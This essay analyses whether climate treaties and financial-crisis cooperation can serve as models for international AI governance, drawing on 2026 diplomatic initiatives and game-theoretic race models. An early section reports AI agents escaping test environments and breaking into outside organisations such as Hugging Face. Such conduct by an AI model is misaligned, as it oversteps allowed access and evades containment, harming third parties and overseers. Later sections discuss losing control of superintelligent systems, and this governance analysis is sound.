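# Can international AI governance follow the model of climate and financial-crisis cooperation? Analogies, limits and precedents

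## What is being compared, and how an argument from analogy works

International AI governance consists of the agreements, institutions and shared practices through which governments and companies try to manage the effects of artificial intelligence across borders. Most of it is voluntary, and much of what covers the most capable systems dates from 2023 or later. People who want more of it usually base their proposals on an existing institution, most often one from nuclear energy. Climate and financial cooperation offer other models, which, unlike nuclear governance, did not develop around a weapon.

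The climate regime combines a treaty system with a scientific panel. Two UN bodies founded the panel, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in 1988 to assess published research for governments. In 1992 governments agreed on a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims and procedures and leaves specific duties to later protocols. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission targets for rich countries. The Paris Agreement of 2015 switched to pledge and review, in which each country chooses its own commitment, reports on it, and faces no penalty for missing it. The European Union has since added a charge on carbon-heavy imports.

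Financial cooperation comes in two kinds, which rest on different incentives. The first is emergency lending by central banks during a panic. In the crisis of 2007–2009, banks outside the United States ran short of dollars, and the US Federal Reserve supplied dollars through swap lines, agreements by which one central bank lends its currency to another against the borrower's own. A few officials could decide this quickly, and the Federal Reserve had a clear interest in doing so because a dollar shortage in Europe soon became a problem for American markets.

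Between crises, international committees write financial rules. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which central bank governors from the leading industrial economies set up in 1974, agrees on how much capital a bank should hold against losses. The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 group of large economies created in 2009, monitors risks to the financial system as a whole. Their standards are soft law, meaning international rules that do not legally bind governments but that governments then write into national law or practice. This work takes years, and every government is tempted to go easy on its own banks. Someone proposing to govern AI "like finance" could mean the lending or the rule-writing, and the success of one is not evidence that the other works.

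### AI diplomacy at the end of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment and hacked the software repository Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta reported that their models had also broken into other organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. By mid-September several heads of AI companies were asking for slower development.

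On 21 September, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, Finnish president Alexander Stubb and Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Twenty-two leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission signed the appeal at its launch. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, by independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification (checking that parties keep an agreement) and convene states once AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

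"Explore" is a weak verb, and the signatories left the thresholds undefined. As Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted, the appeal binds nobody and creates no agency. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. More than thirty countries had backed the appeal by the time the newsletter Regroup Playbook reviewed the Assembly.

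Even the two initiators had not settled on a form. Støre compared the proposed institution with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb told Politico that he also preferred something like the IAEA inside the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because of the UN label, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. The same article reports Støre's hope that the G7 and the coming British presidency of the G20 would take up the subject, since both are more focused than the UN.

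Other governments brought their own proposals to the UN General Assembly in New York. Almost two-thirds of the leaders who spoke there raised AI, according to an internal UN count cited by Regroup Playbook. Britain proposed global principles, Türkiye a UN convention, Singapore a framework convention like the one on climate change, and Austria an instrument on autonomous weapons, while the UN Secretary-General proposed a framework for assessing risks. Germany and Singapore both asked for mandatory testing and incident reporting. President Trump told the Assembly that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme of control", while China's ambassador told the Security Council that he wanted a global framework soon, as The Irish Times reported. Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed that week on a hotline for high-risk AI incidents, but on little else about AI.

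The United States responded to the same incidents on 29 September, when Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI (listed by the White House as SpaceX). The one-page accord commits them to internal controls on their models, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and ensures that problems are fixed. Trump described the accord as "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord contains no penalties and does not specify who picks the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'*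 (2026) pointed out.

That is a little harsh, given what followed. On 3 December officials and the six companies agreed on deadlines of 31 December 2026 for an internal team and an external auditor, and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls and a first board committee meeting, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders will at least be able to see whether the companies meet these deadlines.

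Governments and companies both signed a third text, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), on 9 November. The signatories were six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. They promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agree to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories' list of urgent matters ends with verification in the host government's copy, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), but the Canadian copy omits that word.

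At the end of 2026, the governments most eager for an international institution mostly do not host the leading developers, and the agreement that covers most of the leading American developers includes no foreign government. Political scientists call this arrangement a regime complex, meaning a set of partly overlapping institutions that govern one issue with no clear hierarchy among them. AI has had one for some time, though with very uneven membership. In 2024 the UN counted seven leading international AI initiatives and found that only the seven G7 members belonged to all of them, while about a hundred states belonged to none.

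### The argument and its weak joints

Nearly every proposal to borrow an institution has the same skeleton:

1. Institution X worked for problem P.
2. P and AI are alike in the respects that made X work.
3. So something like X would work for AI.

An argument from analogy is inductive, so true premises make its conclusion more likely but don't guarantee it. How much more likely depends on details that advocates often skip.

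To say that an earlier agreement worked is to make a claim about cause and effect. A country's emissions may fall because its government kept a treaty promise, or because its factories closed. To find out which, one would ideally rerun history without the treaty. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) collects warnings about this problem from people who work with historical cases. Toby Ord notes that history offers no direct counterfactuals, and Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe note that a historian of the early nuclear age has a sample of one. The claim also needs to specify what the agreement succeeded at, because an agreement can get nearly every country to join and do much less to change what those countries do.

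The premise about likeness is harder to establish because it requires AI to resemble X "in the respects that made X work", not just in general. AI and nuclear technology are both dangerous, useful in peace and war, and the object of competition between great powers. Those similarities explain why people want an inspectorate, but not how inspectors could do their job. The IAEA's inspectors can do theirs because uranium and plutonium are scarce physical materials, so the case for an "IAEA for AI" has to rest on similarities that make inspection possible.

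Compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models, is a partial counterpart to nuclear material. It comes from chips, which are tangible and which few firms can make. Girish Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz discusses, base their case for governing compute on these features. They also note that chips are harder to detect because they give off no radiation, and that a developer can release the weights of a trained model (the numbers that make it up), which nobody can do with a reactor. The common objection that "AI is software" therefore applies to only some parts of the nuclear precedent.

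To decide which respects are relevant, one needs a theory of why X worked. Many disputes about analogies are really about that theory, even when they sound like disputes about AI. For example, the Federal Reserve lent abroad in 2008. Someone who believes it did so because central bankers had long habits of cooperation will want to build such habits among AI regulators. Someone who believes it was protecting American markets will look for a country with a comparable stake in rescuing foreigners from an AI accident. The two may reach different conclusions even if they agree on every fact about AI.

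When a proposal calls for "something like X", each change made to X to suit AI makes X's record weaker evidence of whether the proposal would work. An "IAEA for AI" that tracked no material, sent no inspectors and relied on companies' own reports might be a good idea, but we could learn almost nothing about its prospects from the IAEA's history.

### Blueprints, functions and warnings

How closely a precedent must resemble AI governance depends on what the precedent is used for. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Her main finding is that these works often use the comparison in ways that don't require the two fields to be closely similar.

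The most demanding use of an analogy is as a blueprint for copying a whole institution, including its membership, powers and procedures, which requires the entire mechanism to carry over. The IAEA is a frequent candidate in Hatz's sample, but the same works give many reasons for doubt. The agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules, software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, private firms lead AI development, the technology changes faster than institutions respond, and no event has given governments a shared view of the danger. Many of the writers conclude that no single existing body should be replicated for AI.

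Borrowing a single function requires much less similarity between the two fields. Regroup Playbook, for example, proposes learning from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which grew out of a 1944 conference in Chicago. The British and American delegations there fought over routes and fares and never really settled the dispute, but their technical subcommittees agreed on weather reports, air traffic control and pilot licences, and national regulators have applied the resulting standards ever since. Aviation also keeps accident investigation separate from legal liability, so pilots and airlines can report near misses without fearing that the reports will end up in court. Near-miss reporting could work for AI even if AI has little else in common with aviation, because it depends on a legal protection that legislatures could also grant to AI developers. The analogy gives less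 reason to expect that developers would then report honestly. An airline that hides a fault risks its own passengers, but it is less clear that a developer who hides one bears most of the harm.

The remaining use of analogy is to warn, and Hatz suggests that here the insight comes from the differences between two fields. That seems true of some warnings, such as critics' claim that nuclear-style inspection would fail for AI because code is easy to copy. Other warnings depend on similarities. In 1946 the United States offered the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. According to Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as a scheme to make American dominance permanent. The lesson for AI, that rivals will reject any plan that freezes one country's lead, follows only if today's rivals would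 see such a plan as the Soviet Union saw that one.

Hatz also says the nuclear precedent widens the range of options people are willing to discuss. Physicists and officials proposed international control of atomic energy to presidents and prime ministers, who listened, so an equally bold idea for AI need not be absurd. This is a fair point about which ideas leaders will consider, but it does not show that such ideas work, since the bold nuclear plans failed.

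Her review leaves out works that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case, so the 43 works it covers come largely from writers who had already found the comparison worth pursuing. This sample can show that the analogy has several uses, but not how often it misleads. Hatz also worries that as AI advances, the most fitting analogy may change faster than scholars can publish on it.

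### Who would build it

If both premises hold for some institution, the conclusion is that a similar body would work for AI if it existed. The argument doesn't give anyone a reason to create that body.

Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar who was principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, pressed this objection in October 2026. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) reviews a book of more than 600 pages by Matthijs Maas on the global governance of AI. Maas rejects the search for a single blueprint and proposes working with the existing regime complex, since overlapping bodies allow for experiment and suit a world of many powers. Chesterman admires much of this and finds it optimistic. His main complaint is about the word "we", which he counts more than 400 times in the book. Maas argues that "we" should govern AI better, but Chesterman finds him much less clear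 about which of "us" has both the power and a motive to do so, and remarks that this leaves the architecture without an architect.

Chesterman argues that power over AI is divided between states and private firms. States control markets, infrastructure and strategic supplies, and American export controls on chips show how much that can matter. Private firms decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. Chesterman sees this division in the wording of the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024. In it, states commit to bringing their own digital laws into line with international law, but only "call on" technology companies to respect human rights. He adds that states also use their power inconsistently. The Biden administration put controls on the weights of some advanced models in January 2025, and its successor declined to enforce the rule.

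The diplomacy of that autumn largely supports his view. The Finnish-Norwegian appeal names its addressees, which many academic proposals fail to do, but it gives them no reason to comply. The Paris Call is the best evidence against his view, because OpenAI and Anthropic signed it alongside six governments. How much that matters depends on how they behave when keeping a promise goes against their interests.

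Matthias Spielkamp of the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch argues that society is losing control of the technology only in the sense that it is losing control of the companies. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he says that a world treaty would take years while the companies carried on, whereas the European Union and the United States could now enforce their existing laws against computer intrusion and make developers liable. If Spielkamp is right, international institutions are partly a distraction. But national enforcement is limited by a government's jurisdiction and its willingness to act, and Trump's preference for "tremendous self-regulation" leaves that willingness in doubt in the United States, where it would matter most.

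Chesterman uses climate change as a warning. The climate crisis is slow and the science fairly clear, yet action is still difficult, whereas AI is a fast-moving challenge on which experts disagree and governments are even less willing to coordinate. Whether AI is therefore the harder case depends on why climate cooperation has been hard. If the main obstacle was that nearly every country had to rebuild its energy supply, then frontier AI might be easier in that one respect, because only a few firms in a few countries develop it, and harder in the others.

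### Four questions for any precedent

The gaps in the argument suggest what to ask of an institution before anyone borrows from it:

- What problem did it solve?
- Who had reason to comply?
- What could the parties check?
- How fast could the rules change?

The first two questions make explicit the theory of why the institution worked, and the one about compliance also covers Chesterman's missing builder. The other two are about conditions that are especially likely to fail in the case of AI.

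The slogan "a Paris Agreement for AI" refers to a climate treaty that solved a problem of participation. (The Paris Call of November 2026 has little in common with that treaty beyond the city.) Kyoto had set binding targets for rich countries only, and the United States never ratified it. The Paris Agreement let countries write their own pledges, and nearly all of them joined. Broad membership matters for climate because emissions from everywhere add up in one atmosphere. It matters less for the dangers of frontier models, at least at first, because a treaty with 190 members but without the United States and China would leave out most of the activity it was meant to govern.

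Governments had reason to join because they set their own terms, and any pressure to keep their word came from concern for their reputation and from voters at home. Under the White House accord, AI companies already make voluntary commitments and report to a committee, with no penalties. This is roughly pledge and review, with companies in place of countries. People who use the slogan presumably want something stronger, but the precedent they have chosen does little to support it.

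Outsiders can check a country's emissions by estimating the tonnes from the fuel it burns. Developers can count the operations used to train a model, but there is no agreed unit for how dangerous the model is. The climate timetable suits AI even less well. Countries renew their Paris pledges every five years, and less time than that has passed since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

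## What states gain by cooperating, free-riding or racing

Whether a government has reason to comply depends on what it gains or loses by its own choice, given what other governments choose. Economists study this with small models in which the numbers are invented and mainly their ranking matters. Climate cooperation, emergency lending and an AI race all involve spillovers, which are costs or benefits that one country's actions impose on others, but in these models they give governments quite different reasons to help.

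### Ten countries and one atmosphere

Suppose ten identical countries each decide whether to cut one unit of emissions. A country that makes the cut bears a cost of 4.5, and each of the ten countries gains 1 because they all share the atmosphere. A stable climate is a public good because nobody can keep a country from enjoying it, and one country's enjoyment leaves no less for the others.

A country that cuts gives up 4.5 and gets back 1 from its own cut, which leaves it 3.5 worse off than not cutting. This is true however many others cut, because it benefits from their cuts either way. So no country cuts, even though each would gain 5.5 if all ten did, receiving 10 and giving up 4.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if everyone had cooperated. A country that benefits from the others' cuts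 without making its own is free-riding.

A treaty can help because its members decide together. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) modelled countries as first choosing whether to sign. The signatories then jointly choose what to do, and finally each remaining country chooses for itself. He assumed that signatories always keep their promises. With the numbers above, the outcome depends on how many countries sign.

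| Signatories | Do they cut? | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No, since each would lose 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Yes | 0.5 | 5 |
| 6 | Yes | 1.5 | 6 |
| 10 | Yes | 5.5 | none left |

A treaty among five countries is stable. If one leaves, the remaining four would lose by cutting, so they stop, and the leaver ends up with 0 instead of 0.5. A sixth country stays out because it gets 5 as an outsider and would get only 1.5 as a member. In general, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above the ratio of cost to benefit, which is 4.5 here. The treaty achieves 27.5 of the 55 that full cooperation would bring, and most of that 27.5 goes to outsiders.

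Each of the five countries stays because the other four would stop cutting if it left. If one country left a treaty of all ten, the other nine would still gain by cutting, so they would continue, and the leaver would get 9 instead of 5.5. Barrett also let the game repeat forever, so that countries could punish a cheat by withholding their own cuts for a while. That didn't help much, because countries punish a cheat only if they wouldn't collectively prefer to forgive and start again. With these numbers, that condition again limits full cooperation to groups of five or fewer.

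Barrett finds that treaties hold best when they achieve little. If a cut costs 9.5, all ten countries sign, but each gains only 0.5. If it costs 1.5, only two sign, although full cooperation would now be worth 8.5 to each country. In one of Barrett's own examples, 150 countries can all cooperate, but each bears a cost of 149 for a benefit of 150. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, had already used two other models to show that such treaties improve little on doing nothing when many countries share a resource.

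Barrett concludes that the hard part is getting countries to join, since free-riders remain outside a treaty even if every member complies. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and the Kyoto Protocol had nothing similar. Barrett argues that ozone was also an easier problem because a ban was worth so much relative to its cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted.

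He acknowledges that the model leaves out a lot. Real countries differ in size, and a very large one keeps more of the benefit of its own cuts, so it has somewhat more reason to act alone.

### A lender with its own banks to protect

In a financial panic, by contrast, one country may gain by paying for everyone. Suppose foreign banks run short of dollars. The Federal Reserve can lend them dollars, through their own central banks, at an expected loss of 1. If it refuses, there is a 30% chance that the panic spreads to American banks within days and costs them 20, an expected loss of 6. Lending therefore leaves the United States 5 better off, even though other countries benefit without sharing the cost. The Federal Reserve also can't wait for somebody else to act, because no other central bank issues dollars.

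The lender acts out of self-interest here, so the loan requires neither generosity nor a treaty. But at these numbers lending no longer pays once the chance of contagion falls below 5%, so a country whose banks have few links to American markets couldn't count on help.

Countries lack that interest when they write rules between crises. Suppose strict bank rules in two financial centres are worth 4 to each, and lax rules in both are worth 2 to each. If only one centre is lax, it attracts business and gets 5, while its strict rival gets 1. Each does better by being lax whatever the other does, so this is again a prisoner's dilemma, but a milder one than climate because it has only two players. In Barrett's model, two countries can always sustain full cooperation if they keep interacting, can see what the other does, and care enough about the future. Here, each centre would relax its rules if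 the other did.

### Two states and an AI race

Now suppose two states choose whether to pace frontier AI development, holding it to a speed at which safety work can keep up, or to race. If both pace, each gets B = 6. A state that races while the other paces wins a prize of W = 10, but racing brings, with probability q, a disaster that costs each state D = 20. If the other state paces, pacing is the better reply when

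B > W − qD, or q > (W − B)/D = (10 − 6)/20 = 0.2.

Suppose that if both states race, they have equal chances of the prize, so each expects 5. If only one races, the other gets nothing. Suppose also, for now, that the disaster is as likely with two racers as with one.

| What happens | Payoff if q = 0.1 | Payoff if q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 6 | 6 |
| You race, the other paces | 8 | 4 |
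| Both race | 3 | −1 |
| You pace, the other races | −2 | −6 |

If q is 0.1, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. If q is 0.3, they are in an assurance game, in which each prefers to cooperate if and only if it expects the other to cooperate. Which game they are playing therefore depends on how dangerous racing is. An adviser who puts q at 0.1 will recommend racing even if he is certain that China will cooperate, while the recommendation of one who puts it at 0.3 will depend on what he expects China to do.

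Both governments must be worried for them to cooperate. If Washington believes q is 0.1, it races whatever Beijing does, and Beijing then does better by racing too, even if it believes q is 0.3. When both are worried, the more worried a state is, the less confident it needs to be that the other will pace. At q = 0.3 it should pace if it is at least 71% sure that the other will, and at q = 0.5 it needs to be only 45% sure. Better ways of checking on a rival are therefore very useful in an assurance game, whereas in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, certainty that the rival is pacing would only make racing more tempting.

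*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) develops a fuller version of this model for superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in almost everything of economic value. It fixes the chance of catastrophe from racing at 15%, based on surveys of AI researchers, and varies how bad the catastrophe would be. (With a 15% risk, the simple model above becomes an assurance game once D passes about 27.) It also lets one state be ahead. The model produces four situations: both states pause whatever the other does, both race, both would pause if they trusted each other, or the leader pauses while the state behind it races to catch up. Racing is most likely when the two are nearly level, because a little corner-cutting can then decide who wins. A pause is easier to sustain when the prize is smaller or when there is doubt about whether anyone can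 build superintelligence.

Roussel and colleagues think perceptions of the danger are rising. They cite open letters from researchers and a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. However, the model depends on what governments believe, and this evidence only covers scientists and voters. Roussel and colleagues concede that room for a moratorium currently looks limited.

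Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. The last two rows of the table show why. Against a rival that is already racing, racing leaves a state 5 better off than pacing at both values of q. The disaster strikes both states whichever of them causes it, so the harm appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. A worse disaster therefore doesn't slow either state, and only widens the range of conditions in which both race and both expect to lose by it, which Tan calls the "suicide region".

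The two results conflict less than they seem to. Tan compares his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which restraint becomes stable once the harm from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of being first. He notes that they model states that have yet to choose whether to race, whereas he models a race already under way, in which a rival's acceleration is a given. Neither model can be used to determine whether states in the AI race of 2026 still have that choice, which is a factual question. A second difference is that the cancellation is exact only if a second racer adds nothing to the danger. In the example above, if the second racer raised the probability of disaster by more than 25 percentage points, dropping out would be the better choice even if the rival kept going.

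Tan proposes two remedies. The first is to share the prize. If the winner had to give up 30% of it, racing alone would bring 7 instead of 10, and the threshold for q would fall from 0.2 to 0.05. The second is to make whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the harm to both sides, which in his model requires a penalty of 2D. He argues that this would deter unsafe deployment even though nobody could collect the penalty after an existential disaster. His argument is hard to accept in the case of superpowers, because no court could make either of them pay, and Barrett's work suggests that threats nobody would carry out don't sustain agreements.

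Some governments may not regard racing as a dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two unsafe developers earn 2 each per round and two safe ones earn 1. Game theorists call this Deadlock. Both sides prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, so they have nothing to negotiate. The game becomes a dilemma only because the risk of disaster accumulates over the race. Two safe players expect 59 in total, while two unsafe ones expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so the unsafe pair does worse once the risk exceeds about 13%. A government that sees little danger and thinks of slowing down mainly as lost growth may believe it is in Deadlock.

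The small number of players should help. Two states that deal with each other repeatedly can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma, as two financial centres can, because each can retaliate if the other cheats. But if winning the AI race gives one side lasting dominance, the loser can no longer retaliate, so much depends on how quickly a cheat could win. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers agreements backed by mechanisms built into AI chips, estimates that breaking an agreement would look rational only to a state that put its odds of winning at 3 to 1 or better, assuming that states value victory at no more than one and a half times what they have under the agreement. For states that value extra territory and resources in proportion to their quantity, the paper suggests a multiple between 2 and 10, which would make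 agreements much less stable.

### Total effort, the weakest participant and the best single effort

A two-player race is only one of the problems AI governance faces. Public goods differ in how individual efforts combine, which affects how much free-riding to expect.

Limiting climate change depends on countries' total effort. A tonne of emissions cut in one country helps as much as a tonne cut in another, so each country can hope the others will do more. Other public goods depend on the weakest participant. A dyke protects an island only up to the height of its lowest stretch, and a landowner who neglects his part floods his own land as well as his neighbours'. A third type depends on the best single effort. If one country can deflect an asteroid, a second deflection adds nothing, and every country would prefer that another pay for the first.

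*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested these differences in the laboratory. Theory predicted that people would free-ride least when the smallest contribution determines how much of the public good everyone gets, and most when the largest contribution does. The results strongly confirmed this prediction.

Preventing misuse of AI depends mostly on the developer with the weakest safeguards. If nine developers build models that refuse to help design a pathogen and a tenth releases an equally capable model that doesn't refuse, the nine have achieved little. Only developers with sufficiently capable models matter, so the group is small at first but grows as capabilities spread.

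Safety research is closer to the best-single-effort type. Once somebody finds a reliable way to control a model and publishes it, everyone can use it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that AI safety, as a public good, may be underfunded by default, and proposes a joint international project to fund it. The underfunding is probably less severe than the theory implies, since a leading developer needs control methods for its own products, much as the Federal Reserve has its own reason to lend. But the developer also has a motive to keep its best methods secret if they are commercially useful. Using a method may also slow a developer down, so even if the research succeeds, protection still depends on every developer using the method.

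Pacing also depends on the weakest participant, because the least restrained developer determines how fast the frontier advances. The one exception is a leader far ahead of everyone else, which can slow the frontier on its own until the others catch up.

The laboratory experiments found little free-riding, but this isn't very reassuring for AI governance because the weakest player in those games couldn't profit so greatly from being the weakest. A landowner who neglects his dyke saves some work but his land floods, while a state that neglects pacing might win the race.

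### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Many people hope that fear of catastrophe will make states cooperate where treaties can't. Economists have tested this idea in games and found that whether fear leads players to cooperate depends on whether they know what threshold triggers the catastrophe.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each to a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid each group member €0.05, but if the pool fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, neither of which was binding.

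In the simplest version of the game, the threshold was 150 chips, or fifteen per player. If everyone contributes fifteen, it costs each player €6, returns €7.50 and avoids the €15 loss. A player who withholds her five expensive chips saves €5 but causes everyone, including herself, to lose €15. Each player therefore does better by contributing if the others do, which makes this an assurance game.

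In another version, the threshold was a random number between 100 and 200, which the players learned only after they had contributed. Each expensive chip cost €1 and lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point. The player who bought it got back €0.20, made up of €0.15 from the lower risk and the €0.05 payment, while the group as a whole got back €2. This made the game a prisoner's dilemma again, although the disaster was as bad as before.

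The students behaved much as the theory predicts. Eight of ten groups avoided disaster when they knew both the threshold and the size of the loss, and each of the two failures was caused by a single player who fell far short of a pledge. All ten groups succeeded when they knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. All twenty groups failed when the threshold was uncertain, including ten that also faced an uncertain loss. Average contributions fell from about 151 chips to 77.

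Pledges rose slightly, from 14.7 chips per player with a known threshold to 15.8 with an uncertain one. But 82% of players facing the uncertain threshold gave less than they had pledged, whereas 98% of those facing the known threshold gave at least as much as they had pledged. Barrett and Dannenberg see a similar pattern in climate diplomacy, where countries agree on a goal and then pledge less than it requires.

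*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) examines how precisely players must know the threshold for collective action to succeed. In theory, the dividing line is a range of 15.8 chips, which is the €15 loss divided by the €0.95 that an expensive chip costs its buyer after the €0.05 payment. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with narrower ranges than before, and the results fitted the theory closely. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155 chips, four of ten groups made themselves completely safe and the other six had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss. When it lay between 140 and 160, no group escaped.

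These were single-round games. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 240 people played in groups of six over ten rounds, so they had time to react to one another. The threshold was either known to be $120 or uncertain, anywhere from $0 to $240, and some groups facing the uncertain threshold got a warning halfway through that narrowed the range. Uncertainty did less damage here. Groups that faced it without a warning contributed $101 on average, against $119 when the threshold was certain. Of the groups without a warning, 30% would have reached a $120 threshold, compared with 70% of those that got a precise warning ($108 to $132) and 40% of those that got a vague one ($84 to $156). With only ten groups of each kind, even the gap between 30% and 70% was not statistically significant.

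For AI, the threshold would be the level of capability at which developers lose control of a model, or at which a model makes mass-casualty weapons easy to build. Nobody knows that level to within a few percent. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, found that an uncertain threshold is particularly harmful when the smallest contribution determines the group's result, because the other players can't make up for one who gives little. Pacing AI development appears to involve both an uncertain threshold and this dependence on the smallest contribution.

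Under the formula, the range of uncertainty that cooperation can tolerate grows with the size of the loss. If the students had stood to lose €150 each, the line would have been at about 158 chips, and the range from 100 to 200 would have been narrow enough. If an AI catastrophe is as bad as some researchers fear, governments might cooperate despite considerable uncertainty about where it begins. But they would have to believe the loss would be that large, which is disputed. The students, by contrast, knew exactly what was at stake, or at least the range, and a computer deducted their losses automatically.

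In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, proposes that governments choose the threshold themselves. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI systems doing a fast-growing share of AI research, at which specified work would slow or pause. Negotiators could make this threshold as precise as they like. But in the experiments, crossing the threshold triggered the loss automatically, while a state that crossed an agreed threshold would suffer only what its rivals chose to do about it, so they would again need to make their threats credible. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is the rational choice.

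### Does racing defeat itself?

The most ambitious argument for cooperation starts from the assumptions used to justify racing. Advocates of an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence believe that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if this is true, racing is extremely dangerous even for the state that is ahead.

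A decisive advantage would have to overcome nuclear deterrence, so China and Russia would see an American project nearing completion as a threat to their existence. They would have reason to attack its data centres before it finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. They might instead steal the results and keep pace, which would erase the American lead. If the spying failed, the risk of war would rise. Katzke and Futerman see only a few ways to avoid this. The rivals could be unaware of what is at stake, but then there would be no race. The United States could hide the project, which its size makes unlikely. Or China could think it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

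A system able to defeat the armies of great powers would also be extremely dangerous if its developers lost control of it, and the sudden leap in ability that a decisive advantage requires would leave little time to develop controls. Even if the United States won the race and kept control of the system, a few people there would hold enormous power, which would undermine the goal of defending democracy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states face a trust dilemma (also called an assurance game) and will race only if they expect others to.

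That conclusion requires D to be large compared with W − B, but the assumption of decisive advantage increases both. If superintelligence can defeat every army, losing control of it is worse, and being the only one to have it is worth more. Katzke and Futerman argue convincingly that the danger grows, but less clearly that it grows faster than the value of sole possession. Their own example favors building superintelligence when there is no agreement. In it, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. A government that considers defeat as bad as extinction would then go ahead, unless an agreement brought the 20% below 10%.

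Opponents of slowing down concentrate on what happens if only one side does it. The American Enterprise Institute, as Roussel and colleagues report, argued that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and pointed to the head of Alibaba, who had announced a plan for superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. Lee Kwang-hyung, a former president of the South Korean university KAIST, explains in the *Korea JoongAng Daily* that an American president would hesitate because loss of control is a danger to humanity at some later date, while China's pursuit is a problem for him today. The argument holds for pacing alone, since the table gives −2 or −6 for pacing against a racer, the worst outcome in either column. But people often use it against pacing together as well, where it does not apply.

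In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more open race could be safer, because the most dangerous time is a long period of uncertainty in which states misjudge each other's progress. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that racing already makes companies cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences worsen as the systems improve. Kreps's argument depends on openness as well as speed, but states in a close race have good reasons to hide what they are doing.

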